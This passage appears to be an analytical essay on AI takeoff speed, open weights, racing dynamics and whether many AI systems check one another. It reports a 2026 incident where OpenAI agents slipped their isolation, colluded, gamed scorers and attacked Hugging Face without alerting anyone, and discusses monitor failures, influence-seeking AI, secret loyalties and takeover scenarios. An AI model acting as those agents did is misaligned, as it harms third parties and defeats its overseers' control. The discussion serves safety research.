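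Faster progress makes this harder even when the lag stays the same. Suppose followers are always six months behind and defenders need the whole six months to prepare for each new danger. If a new danger appears once a year, defenders prepare for one at a time and have six months to recover before the next. If one appears every three months, they are always preparing for two at once. If the lag shrinks as well, they can't finish preparing for any of them in time. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several such threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI systems. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and is much less confident that society could adapt to systems that act against their users.

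### Protection against concentrated power

A head-start programme lets one company decide whose software gets protection first. Glasswing's partners benefit directly, while a small business or a hospital in a poor country has to wait. A government could also override the company's decision. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company suspended the model worldwide, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Customers who had built their defences around Fable 5 lost access to it, but they could have kept using an open-weight model.

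AISI worries about the misuse of open models but also describes their benefits. Users can run them without sending private data to another company, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

Naam makes the political case most forcefully. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and considers concentrated power "the greatest risk" of AI. He thinks AI is much more like the printing press than like nuclear weapons. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI called for full control over printing because it could spread evil as well as useful books. Within a few decades, Martin Luther had used the press to break the Church's monopoly. Naam concludes that rulers often call a technology dangerous when it is mainly dangerous to them, and that the proposed controls on AI could lead to tyranny.

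The history is a good reason to distrust people who ask for exclusive control. It is less useful for judging what AI can do, since an AI might be able to break into a thousand companies overnight, which no book could do. Naam accepts that this difference matters and says he would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could pose a real risk of extinction. So people who agree with him about tyranny can still disagree with him about open weights if they think such a model is likely within a few years.

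Naam also thinks that several competing closed developers are much better than a single laboratory, and that open models add further protection. This weakens the case for publishing any given dangerous model, because competition alone provides some of the benefit. However, the suspension of Fable 5 shows a limit of this argument. Competing companies in the same country restrain one another, but their government can give orders to all of them. Open weights and developers in other countries also protect users against that government.

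In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration* (often shortened to d/acc) as a way to avoid both dangers. People would deliberately speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't require a central authority, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. His examples include software that people can prove is secure and cleaner indoor air. Air filters make every airborne disease spread less easily and, unlike a general AI model, are of no use to an attacker.

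Defensive acceleration supports sharing many things, but not releasing every model. For example, it favours giving away a tool that repairs code, but would favour waiting before publishing a model that also writes exploits. It can't always separate the two, because a tool that finds flaws to fix them could also help attackers find flaws to exploit. Buterin's approach also depends on somebody paying for defences that benefit everyone, and companies have little commercial reason to fund defences such as cleaner air in other people's buildings.

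### The cost in caution

Openness might do less harm through misuse than by making developers hurry. Bostrom examined this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and thought developers would probably do good by sharing their safety methods and goals. But if they also shared their code and scientific results, the competition would become closer around the time advanced AI arrived. The winner would then be more likely to be a developer who had used no safety method that took time or reduced performance.

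He noted that the answer depends partly on whose interests count. If openness speeds up progress, people alive today are more likely to live long enough to benefit from advanced AI. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a long delay to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the competitive pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, which first appeared in 2013. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between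 the teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d* and chooses a safety level of *s*. The second team can just overtake the leader by choosing a safety level of *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It therefore prefers to overtake whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so a leader that wants to win can't choose a safety level above *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader publishes its research and its lead falls to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

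Adding teams usually shrinks the leader's lead. If the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to match that rival's recklessness. This suggests that even publishing test scores, which helps outsiders prepare, could add to the danger.

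The percentages come from invented inputs, so only their direction is informative. The model also fits a sudden takeoff better than a gradual one, because it has a single race that decides everything. In a gradual takeoff, developers compete over many releases. A company that loses one round can still sell its next model, and it may lose customers over a careless release before carelessness kills anyone. Both facts weaken the incentive to skip precautions, though less so towards the end of the takeoff if developers come to believe that the next release will decide who stays ahead.

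In the model, a promise by the winner to share its finished AI with everyone could also make developers more careful, because losing would be less frightening and the enmity *e* would fall. If the lead and the enmity both fall by half, *d*/*e* stays the same and so does the danger. Sharing research during the race reduces the lead, while promising to share the benefits afterwards reduces the enmity, and a developer can do one without the other. Sutskever drew the same distinction in his 2016 email to Musk. Such a promise would slow the race only if OpenAI's rivals believed the company would keep it after winning.

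## Whether many AI systems keep one another in check

Altman told Levy that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. The bad actor could also be an AI system that no longer does what its holder wants. Other systems would have to be able and inclined to stop it, and having many systems doesn't guarantee either.

"Many AIs" can mean many systems running at once, many people or organisations holding them, or many independent sets of goals that the systems act on. One of these numbers can be large while another is small, though people who favour a multipolar world often assume that they rise together.

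| Arrangement | Systems | Holders | Independent sets of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a thousand copies of its model | 1,000 | 1 | Probably 1 |
| A thousand people each run a copy of the same open-weight model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 if the copies obey their holders, perhaps 1 if they don't |
| Three companies each run one model that they trained themselves | 3 | 3 | Up to 3 |

If AI systems obey their holders, there are about as many independent sets of goals as there are holders. But disobedient systems act on the goals they got from training, so the number would then be closer to the number of separate training processes. If a thousand people download the same flawed model, their systems could therefore stop being independent of one another when some are needed to restrain the rest.

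### Similar systems and shared failures

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls a takeoff *homogeneous* if the AI systems in use are very similar, especially in how *aligned* they are, meaning how far they try to do what people want. In a heterogeneous takeoff, the systems come from very different training, so some may be aligned while others are not. Hubinger treats homogeneity as separate from the takeoff's speed and the number of powers involved. Many companies and states could develop AI slowly, with none of them dominating, and still end up with nearly the same system.

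Hubinger expects a fairly homogeneous takeoff, mainly for economic reasons. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer can run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent or buy one than to train a competitor. A state that insists on having its own model will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each model to help build the next, which may pass on the earlier model's good or bad tendencies. Reckless latecomers might do something different, but he thinks their systems will be too far behind to matter much.

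If he is right, aligned systems won't be there to restrain misaligned ones, because nearly all systems will be aligned or nearly none will be. Misaligned systems could also coordinate easily and wait until they could all act at once, so people might get no warning from smaller failures.

Critics reply that systems built with the same algorithms can still behave differently. Companies fine-tune models on different data for different jobs, and a model's alignment may depend on that. Hubinger answers that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. For today's models he seems to be only partly right, since people can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Similarity does not guarantee cooperation either. People are biologically much alike and still fight wars, and two identical AI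 systems can conflict if each is trying to make money for a different owner.

Competition is another reason to expect the leading developers to have similar systems. Followers keep up with the leader by copying its methods, hiring its staff and distilling its models, which also makes their systems less independent of the leader's. A developer that worked in isolation would provide a more independent check, but it would probably fall too far behind to restrain the others.

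Shared flaws greatly reduce the value of extra checks. Suppose three AI monitors watch for dangerous actions, and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same action one time in 1,000. If half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw that all three share, they all miss it about one time in 20, and adding more monitors with the same flaw can't bring the rate below that. *Scaling sameness*, from the Gradient Institute, adds that people have trouble noticing such failures, because when every system confidently gives the same wrong answer, the agreement looks like confirmation.

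### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was an unplanned test of how copies from one developer behave when some of them misbehave. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack.

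OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks, about 30 to 40% of which were impossible to complete in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them. Most of the agents that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face were trying to learn how this scorer worked, but OpenAI did not use a scorer that read those records.

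The agents had separate tasks, and one agent's success usually didn't improve another's score. They shared their discoveries anyway, and some gave up their own chance of success to run a risky experiment for the others. When one agent hesitated, another pressed it to keep its promise to run the experiment. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or posted under one another's names, but these disputes were over how to cheat.

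Hardly any of the agents tried to stop the others. Of the 533 active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, though many noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which it tried. Some agents reasoned that alerting people was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board instead.

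In one case, an agent did restrain another. An agent with access to an email account asked the board whether to write to a researcher for permission to use a private dataset, and dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. But the second agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the board. Copies can hold one another to a rule they all learned in training, but probably not to one that none of them learned.

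About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The incident is therefore strong evidence against relying on one developer's systems to police each other, even when they are not all the same model. No other developer's systems took part, so the incident isn't evidence of what they would have done. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain why they were ready to help, and a rival's agents may not have had such training. But if a rival's agents had faced the same impossible tasks, they might have joined for the same reason OpenAI's did.

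The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is also weak evidence about agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board had mostly been looking for a way to cheat. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined.

The incident supports Hubinger's expectation that similar systems will coordinate easily. It fits his prediction about warnings less well, because the agents did not wait until people could no longer respond. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot", but thought it might be the last.

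The check that worked came from Hugging Face, an organisation with its own interests, which locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Most of the agents had stopped running the day before, probably because some outside process had shut them down.

### Using rival developers' AI as a check

The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it. A model from another company would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its agents' private reasoning.

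Naam would like the whole AI community to do this routinely and "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a similar hope, that AI systems could supervise and criticise one another even if none was safe on its own. It compares people to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company and might get the candidates to evaluate each other.

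Suppose the three monitors in the earlier example come from rival developers, and a shared flaw causes only a tenth of each one's misses instead of half. The chance that all three miss a dangerous action then falls from one in 20 to about one in 90. Rivals also have a commercial reason to look hard for one another's mistakes.

That reason could also lead them to exaggerate what they find, and it makes developers reluctant to let them investigate. Anthropic made its cuts to METR's report for fear of helping competitors. A neutral body might avoid this by running one company's model on another's premises and publishing only its conclusions. Someone would also need the authority to act on those conclusions, because a developer could ignore a warning if heeding it meant losing its lead.

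Naam's plan is strongest while progress is slow enough for several developers to have comparable systems, because a model far more capable than the systems checking it could deceive them.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compares efforts to find and suppress harmful AI to an immune system, which works only as long as it understands more than the systems it is meant to catch. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the immune system has to consist largely of AI, which may have the same harmful tendencies. Using AI from several developers reduces this danger but does not remove it if all the developers use training methods that produce such tendencies.

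### Gradual failure with no single culprit

Cross-checking can help only when one system is doing something wrong and another can detect it. But several writers have described how people in a world with many AI systems could gradually lose control of the future, even though nobody could identify one system as the cause.

#### Christiano's two stories

In the gentler of Christiano's two stories, AI makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, but only a little better at achieving what they can't. A police force, for instance, can measure complaints and reported crimes. AI used to reduce both might begin by preventing crimes, but hiding crimes and discouraging complaints would eventually work better. People would notice early failures and choose better measures. As society became more complicated, they would need AI to do this too, and that AI would also be pursuing something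 measurable. People might still be getting richer, so they could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

A rival's monitor would not help much here, because each system would be doing what its holder asked. The best reply is that people already live with bad measures and correct them. Companies have manipulated their accounts for centuries, and investors have learned to employ auditors and look at more than profits. People's ability to keep doing this depends on how quickly new ways of gaming the measures appear, so a slower takeoff would help.

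Christiano's other story involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would perform well in training to get deployed, then make itself useful for as long as that helped it gain influence. During a war or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems might fail and make the crisis worse. Other systems would then have less to gain from good behaviour and might also stop cooperating, causing a collapse that nobody had to plan. Christiano thinks many interacting systems could make this more likely, because they give influence-seeking systems more ways to expand.

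Independent checkers would be more useful in this case, since there would be a hidden tendency to detect. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He notes that developers improve models in small steps, so they might train the tendency away while the models are still bad at acting on it. But if they stop every small failure, they may never see one large enough to persuade people to pay for a real solution.

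Neither story has to end peacefully. A reader pointed out that by the time people tried to take back control, the armies would also consist largely of machines. Christiano describes military leaders who give an order and find that nothing happens. So even a gradual, unplanned failure can leave AI systems with overwhelming force.

#### Critch's automated companies

The researcher Andrew Critch attributes the danger to competition itself. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or machine is responsible. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues regardless of who takes part in it. In Critch's stories, this process is the pressure on companies to produce more.

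In one scenario, companies put AI in charge of management, and at first the AI chief executives consult their boards regularly. Consultation slows a company down, so each board tells its AI to check in less often. The boards would all prefer that every company slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. They eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

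Critics asked why AI that served its shareholders would let this happen. A loyal AI chief executive would warn the board, and its company could earn as much as its rivals and spend the money on what shareholders wanted, including food and water. If the company did neither, they argued, its AI was not aligned, and the story describes ordinary misalignment. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. An AI could follow its board's order to go faster, even while warning that faster decisions would fit the board's wishes less well, and many slightly worse decisions could add up to a disaster.

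The dispute depends largely on how much serving people slows a company's growth. Suppose a company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year. A rival that spends 1% of its profits on human welfare grows by 9.9% and is only about 4% smaller after 50 years. But if consulting people cuts a rival's growth to 5%, it ends up a tenth of the first company's size. The critics seem right that paying for human welfare is cheap. Critch's case is stronger when applied to human supervision, because people can't decide as fast as AI, and the delay puts a company further behind as everything else speeds up.

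Having many independent powers makes Critch's problem worse, because an agreement to slow down has to include more parties. Cross-checking could help verify compliance with an agreement, but it can't make the parties willing to reach one.

#### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to the economy, the state and culture. They argue that these systems have served people reasonably well largely because the systems needed people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies have had to employ people and sell them what they want. Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave citizens some influence even without elections, since even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

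If AI does this work more cheaply, companies and governments lose much of their reason to consider what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which often depend less on their citizens and respond to them less. People might remain comfortable for a long time while their share of wealth and influence shrank. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land and energy because AI-run businesses could use both more profitably.

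Institutions might not restrain one another, even if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money. Citizens who lived on such payments would depend on the government more than it depended on them, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This could happen without any AI wanting power, as long as people found AI more useful than the alternative at each step.

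Norway is a counterexample among oil states, because it was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Similarly, people still own companies, vote and command armies, and they could write their claims into law while governments need their labour. They could also use AI that obeys them to notice and resist their own loss of influence. The disempowerment argument needs an explanation of why they would fail to do this for decades. The best available is competition between states, because a country that insisted on human officials and soldiers might fall behind one that didn't.

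*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could provoke strikes and new laws, or reduce the demand that pays for new data centres, well before people became powerless. Any resulting pause would give people another chance to protect their position.

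### Do several powers remain several?

A world that begins with several comparable powers may not stay that way. In the chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a single dominant power could still emerge after the takeoff.

A breakthrough after the takeoff could give one power a decisive advantage and let it conquer the others. As during the takeoff, the likelihood depends on whether attack or defence advances faster and on how far ahead the leader is.

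Powers could also merge. Bostrom expects groups of copies with a common goal to have an advantage over ordinary organisations, because their members don't need to bargain or watch one another for disloyalty. Such groups could grow much larger than a human company before becoming unmanageable. A reader of Christiano's stories suggested that AI-run companies might combine their goals and become a single system. Some countries would forbid such mergers, but others might permit them in order to gain an advantage.

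Finally, the powers could agree to unite. A treaty could help them avoid arms races and wars, but they would have to agree on how to divide the gains and trust one another to comply. Bostrom suggests that AI could help with compliance, for instance if the parties jointly built a system to enforce their treaty. The result could be a singleton that everyone had consented to. But AI systems that had escaped human control could make the same kind of agreement among themselves and exclude people.

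Several things could still deter one power from attacking another. Nuclear weapons or their successors could make conquest too dangerous. An attacker might also destroy the data centres and factories it wanted to capture, and it would lose a trading partner. However, AI and robots could let each power make nearly everything itself, so trade would protect it less. The balance of power could also shift faster than it does between states today. A politician who wants more power has to win people over, which takes time and is visible to rivals. An AI system can add copies of itself wherever it gets enough chips, so its rivals would need to track the chips.

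Naam thinks people exaggerate AI's tendency towards a single winner. Operating systems tend towards monopoly because each new user makes them more useful to others and switching is inconvenient, but customers can switch between language models easily. The lead has changed hands often since 2024, which supports his view. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam adds that plural societies have lasted well and done the most for their people's freedom. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is different, because he considers fears of runaway AI largely hypothetical, whereas concentrated power has caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century. One reader replied that nobody would feel safer with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

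Naam makes a good case that many AI companies can survive as businesses, at least for now. His historical argument is a weaker guide to the long run, because in every past society the competing powers were made up of people and needed other people to work and fight for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove the need for those other people.

Unification also becomes more likely over time, because powers can merge at any point, while a singleton may never break up. If there were a 1% chance each year that one power permanently absorbed all the others, the chance that several remained after a century would be 37%. If that risk came mainly from new technology, and AI compressed a century of invention into a decade, the chance would fall to 37% after ten years.

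### What depends on takeoff speed

Takeoff speed matters most for cross-checking between developers. This requires several systems of similar ability and enough time for someone to act on the findings, and a sudden takeoff might provide neither. Christiano thinks the basic problems he describes would remain in a sudden takeoff, but would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

Takeoff speed has less effect on whether the systems are independent. Developers have the same reasons to copy successful methods whether takeoff lasts two years or ten, and copies of a model share its flaws however slowly it was developed. A slower takeoff gives people more chances to discover a shared flaw, but they still have to look for it and be willing to pay for different designs.

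The gradual failures happen over years, as companies and governments come to rely on AI, so a slow takeoff makes them more likely relative to a sudden seizure of power by one system. A slow takeoff also makes them easier to prevent, though it doesn't remove the incentives behind them. A government that still depends on its citizens' work has a reason to grant them a lasting share of AI's profits, but may have much less reason once that work is worth little.

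## What control over access can do in a sudden takeoff

Suppose only three months pass between the first useful AI and AI that people can no longer check or correct. Giving everyone access would then achieve little, because developers run the strongest systems in their own data centres before anyone else can use them.

AI companies already use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its outside partners did. If capability grows 10,000-fold over four years, a six-week delay leaves the developer's internal model about 1.3 times as capable as the one it has just released. If the same growth takes three months, the internal model is about 70 times as capable. The developer would also have less reason to release anything in the three-month case, because its AI would be doubling in capability about once a week and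 the chips that serve customers would be worth far more to it in research.

A government that tests models only before their public release would test them too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. Before any customer has used a model, thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model can act against its developer.

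The developer could instead publish every model on the day it finishes training. Everyone would then have the same weights, though not the same number of chips to run them on. But by the time anyone had spent two weeks testing a model, it would be only a quarter as capable as the newest one. Careful people would have to defend themselves with older models against people who had skipped the tests, so even immediate publication would favour Alexander's Dr. Amoral.

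### Why secrecy is not enough

Keeping the weights inside one company avoids that scramble, and Sutskever had this in mind when he wrote of becoming less open. But secrecy only limits who has a system and doesn't ensure that they can control it. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released, so restricting access to the model did not protect Hugging Face from it.

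*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how a company could lose control of an AI system it uses only internally. The company gives the system a growing share of its AI research, such as writing training code, choosing data and grading other models. If the system's aims differ from the company's, the system can use this work to pass its aims on to its successors or to weaken the tools that would detect them. Each generation then does more of the work on the next, and fewer people can follow what it does.

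Apollo's second concern is that a company could accumulate enormous power without the public or the government noticing. Apollo's report recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, set rules for who may use a model and for what, share some information with governments, and prepare for emergencies. These measures have to be in place before a sudden takeoff starts, because a new oversight board could easily take three months just to hire its staff.

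Secrecy helps a careful developer in one way, by protecting the lead that gives it time for safety tests. But this helps only if the developer stops to do the tests, and it may not know how far behind its nearest rival is.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin thinks people exaggerate how helpless everyone else would be against the leader. In July 2025 he replied to AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In one of the scenario's two endings, a superintelligent AI secretly spreads biological weapons through major cities in 2030, then triggers them and kills nearly everyone.

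Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI become almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve. A civilisation with such advanced biotechnology could also filter the air in its buildings, kill germs with ultraviolet light, test the air continuously for unknown pathogens and develop treatments quickly. He expects defenders to have the advantage in software eventually, and he thinks people could use their own AI advisers to resist manipulation by other AIs. He concludes that the world should spread defensive technology and keep others close behind the leader, instead of helping a well-meaning leader get as far ahead as possible. He also supports slowing AI down.

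How well others could defend themselves depends on how far their AI is behind the leader's. Suppose it is four months behind and capability grows 10,000-fold during the takeoff. The leader ends up about twice as capable as the defenders if the takeoff lasts four years, 22 times as capable if it lasts one year, and 460 times as capable if it lasts six months. In a three-month takeoff, the defenders have no useful system before it ends. Buterin described the same problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In his worst case, someone discovers a "magic leap", uses it to find all the other improvements first, and takes over.

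Buterin's point about physical defences is harder to dismiss, because a good air filter catches a virus regardless of how intelligent the virus's designer was. But somebody has to make and install the filters. AI 2027 leaves more than two years between superintelligence and the attack, which is long enough to protect many buildings. If the attack came three months after superintelligence, most of the new filter factories would not have opened yet. Buterin's reply is therefore strong against the scenario he was criticising but weaker against a faster takeoff, in which people would have to rely mainly on defences they had already built.

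The defenders' AI also has to be on their side. By 2030 in the scenario, governments have come to rely on the AI that is plotting against them, so it could sabotage their defences while helping to design them. The scenario also includes a Chinese rival to the American AI, but the two make a deal against humanity's interests. A follower four months behind the leader would protect people only if its developer had solved a control problem that the leader's developer had not.

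### A few people with sole use of AI

If a developer does keep control of its AI, the company's leaders could use the AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger. In the past, anyone who tried to seize a state needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep working, and enough of them could stop a coup by refusing. AI that can do their jobs removes this protection.

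Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to one person. Someone could also give AI a secret loyalty during training. For example, if a company sold such a model to an army, and the army used it to help build later versions, the loyalty could spread through systems the army believed were its own. Finally, a few people could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons.

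A coup requires a smaller lead than world domination, because the plotters need to overpower only their own government. Alexander expected a government to act when it saw a company becoming, say, a quarter as powerful as itself. The government can't do that if the company runs its strongest systems only inside its data centres and officials don't know what those systems can do.

A very fast takeoff also makes some kinds of coup harder. The plotters would have few robots after three months, and an army that still consisted mostly of people could refuse to help them. They would have to deceive its commanders, hack its weapons or take over AI that it already used. AI systems with secret loyalties are more dangerous in a slower takeoff, when armies and ministries have years to adopt them. Plotters also have to let their AI do most of the work, and if it has its own aims, it may keep the power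 it was supposed to seize for them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help anyone, including its developer's leaders, seize power, and having outside auditors search it for secret loyalties. They also recommend giving several independent bodies access to the most dangerous abilities, so that nobody has sole use of them. For example, a country's legislature and courts might each have systems as good as the executive's.

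This last recommendation revives the founders' idea on a much smaller scale. A handful of institutions can get the newest model on the same day, which isn't possible for millions of users. The institutions can also employ people to test it, though they would still have little time. But the plan works only if the developer shares its newest internal model, and the institutions may need the developer's help to run it.

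### Securing the weights

Good security can prevent rivals and criminals from stealing the leader's model. This matters especially in a sudden takeoff, because a thief with enough chips could use the stolen model to continue the leader's research from the same point. The leader would then have a smaller advantage and less time for safety tests.

Companies can make stealing a model's weights slow as well as difficult. If the weights fill two terabytes and the data centre's equipment lets out no more than ten gigabytes a day, copying them over the network would take at least 200 days, longer than a three-month takeoff. The model could still answer large numbers of questions, since text takes up little space. But a spy inside the building might carry the weights out on a disk, or copy the much smaller files that describe how to train the model.

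According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws, and is replacing some outside software with its own. The fixes are good, but the number of flaws also indicates how exposed the company had been, and nobody knows how many remain.

The main objection to relying on security is that it mostly protects a system from outsiders and does not prevent the developer's leaders from misusing it. Isolation makes it harder for AI to escape, but OpenAI's agents found ways around the barriers between them, and a much more capable system would probably find others. A company also has to connect its AI to some of its other computers for it to do useful research.

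### A say over the project instead of a copy of the model

If giving outsiders the model doesn't help, they could instead have some control over the company or project that builds it.

#### Embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every leading AI company host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would investigate incidents. They could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators.

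An evaluator who is already on site can notice a sudden change much sooner than one who has to arrange a visit. METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, so if a three-month takeoff had begun on the first day of the assessment, METR would have finished about two weeks before the takeoff ended. But evaluators who find a problem can't stop the company unless somebody gives them that power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei, in his second essay, proposed a law that would let regulators block a training run or the internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. That would make the evaluators more like bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares them. A company could still appeal to a court or a friendly politician, and the takeoff could end before either had decided.

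#### Worldwide ownership

In 2025 Nick Bostrom proposed Open Global Investment, in which private companies would develop advanced AI and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. Shareholders would vote and receive some of the profits, and each company's home government would oversee it. A foreign state that owned part of the leading company would have less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom sees an advantage in relying on company law and stock markets, which already exist, because nobody would have to design a new international institution during a crisis.

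Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 was a small step in this direction. The company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, so buyers received only about a twentieth of it. Wealthy people and countries can buy far more shares than poor ones, so share ownership represents people very unevenly. Shareholders usually vote once a year, so they could own a large part of the profits and still have no influence over what the company's AI does during a three-month takeoff. Their shares would also be worth little if the company's leaders or its home government ignored the law.

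#### A joint international project

Several governments could instead build the most advanced AI together and agree not to build it separately. Each would have its own staff inside the project, and no country would have to fear that another was about to dominate it. The project could also spend as long as its members wanted on safety tests, because it would have no rival to overtake it.

Governments would have to set up a joint project years in advance. The founders of CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often suggest as a model, needed nearly three years to get from the first resolution in December 1951 to a treaty in force, and they were planning particle research that their armies did not want. A joint project also puts everything in one place, so a failure of control there would affect everyone, and whoever gained control of the project would have no competitor. Its members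 would still have to make sure that none of them was running a secret project.

### Deterrence between states

States may restrain one another even without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no major power would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI. A threatened state would spy on the rival's project, then secretly damage its training runs with cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb its data centres. Since every state could expect this response, none would try to gain such dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

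The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A state can wait until missiles are in the air before it retaliates, because its submarines will survive. To stop a rival's AI, it has to attack before the takeoff has gone too far, and it may not know when that will be. If the progress comes from better software on existing chips, there will be no new buildings for satellites to photograph. A state with good spies might respond in time, but one that expects to notice too late has reason to attack early, perhaps when its rival is doing nothing unusual. Even a successful attack may not be enough if the developer keeps copies of the weights elsewhere.

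*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a US race for superintelligence are reasons not to race. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in military power, because otherwise other states could keep up with their own projects. But such a leap would also give rivals the strongest reason to attack beforehand and make the system hardest to control. Even a controlled system would give the people in charge of it so much power over their own country that democracy might not survive.

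To win the race, a state would therefore have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own political system. If it had a 70% chance of managing each of these, given that it had managed the earlier ones, its overall chance would be about 34%.

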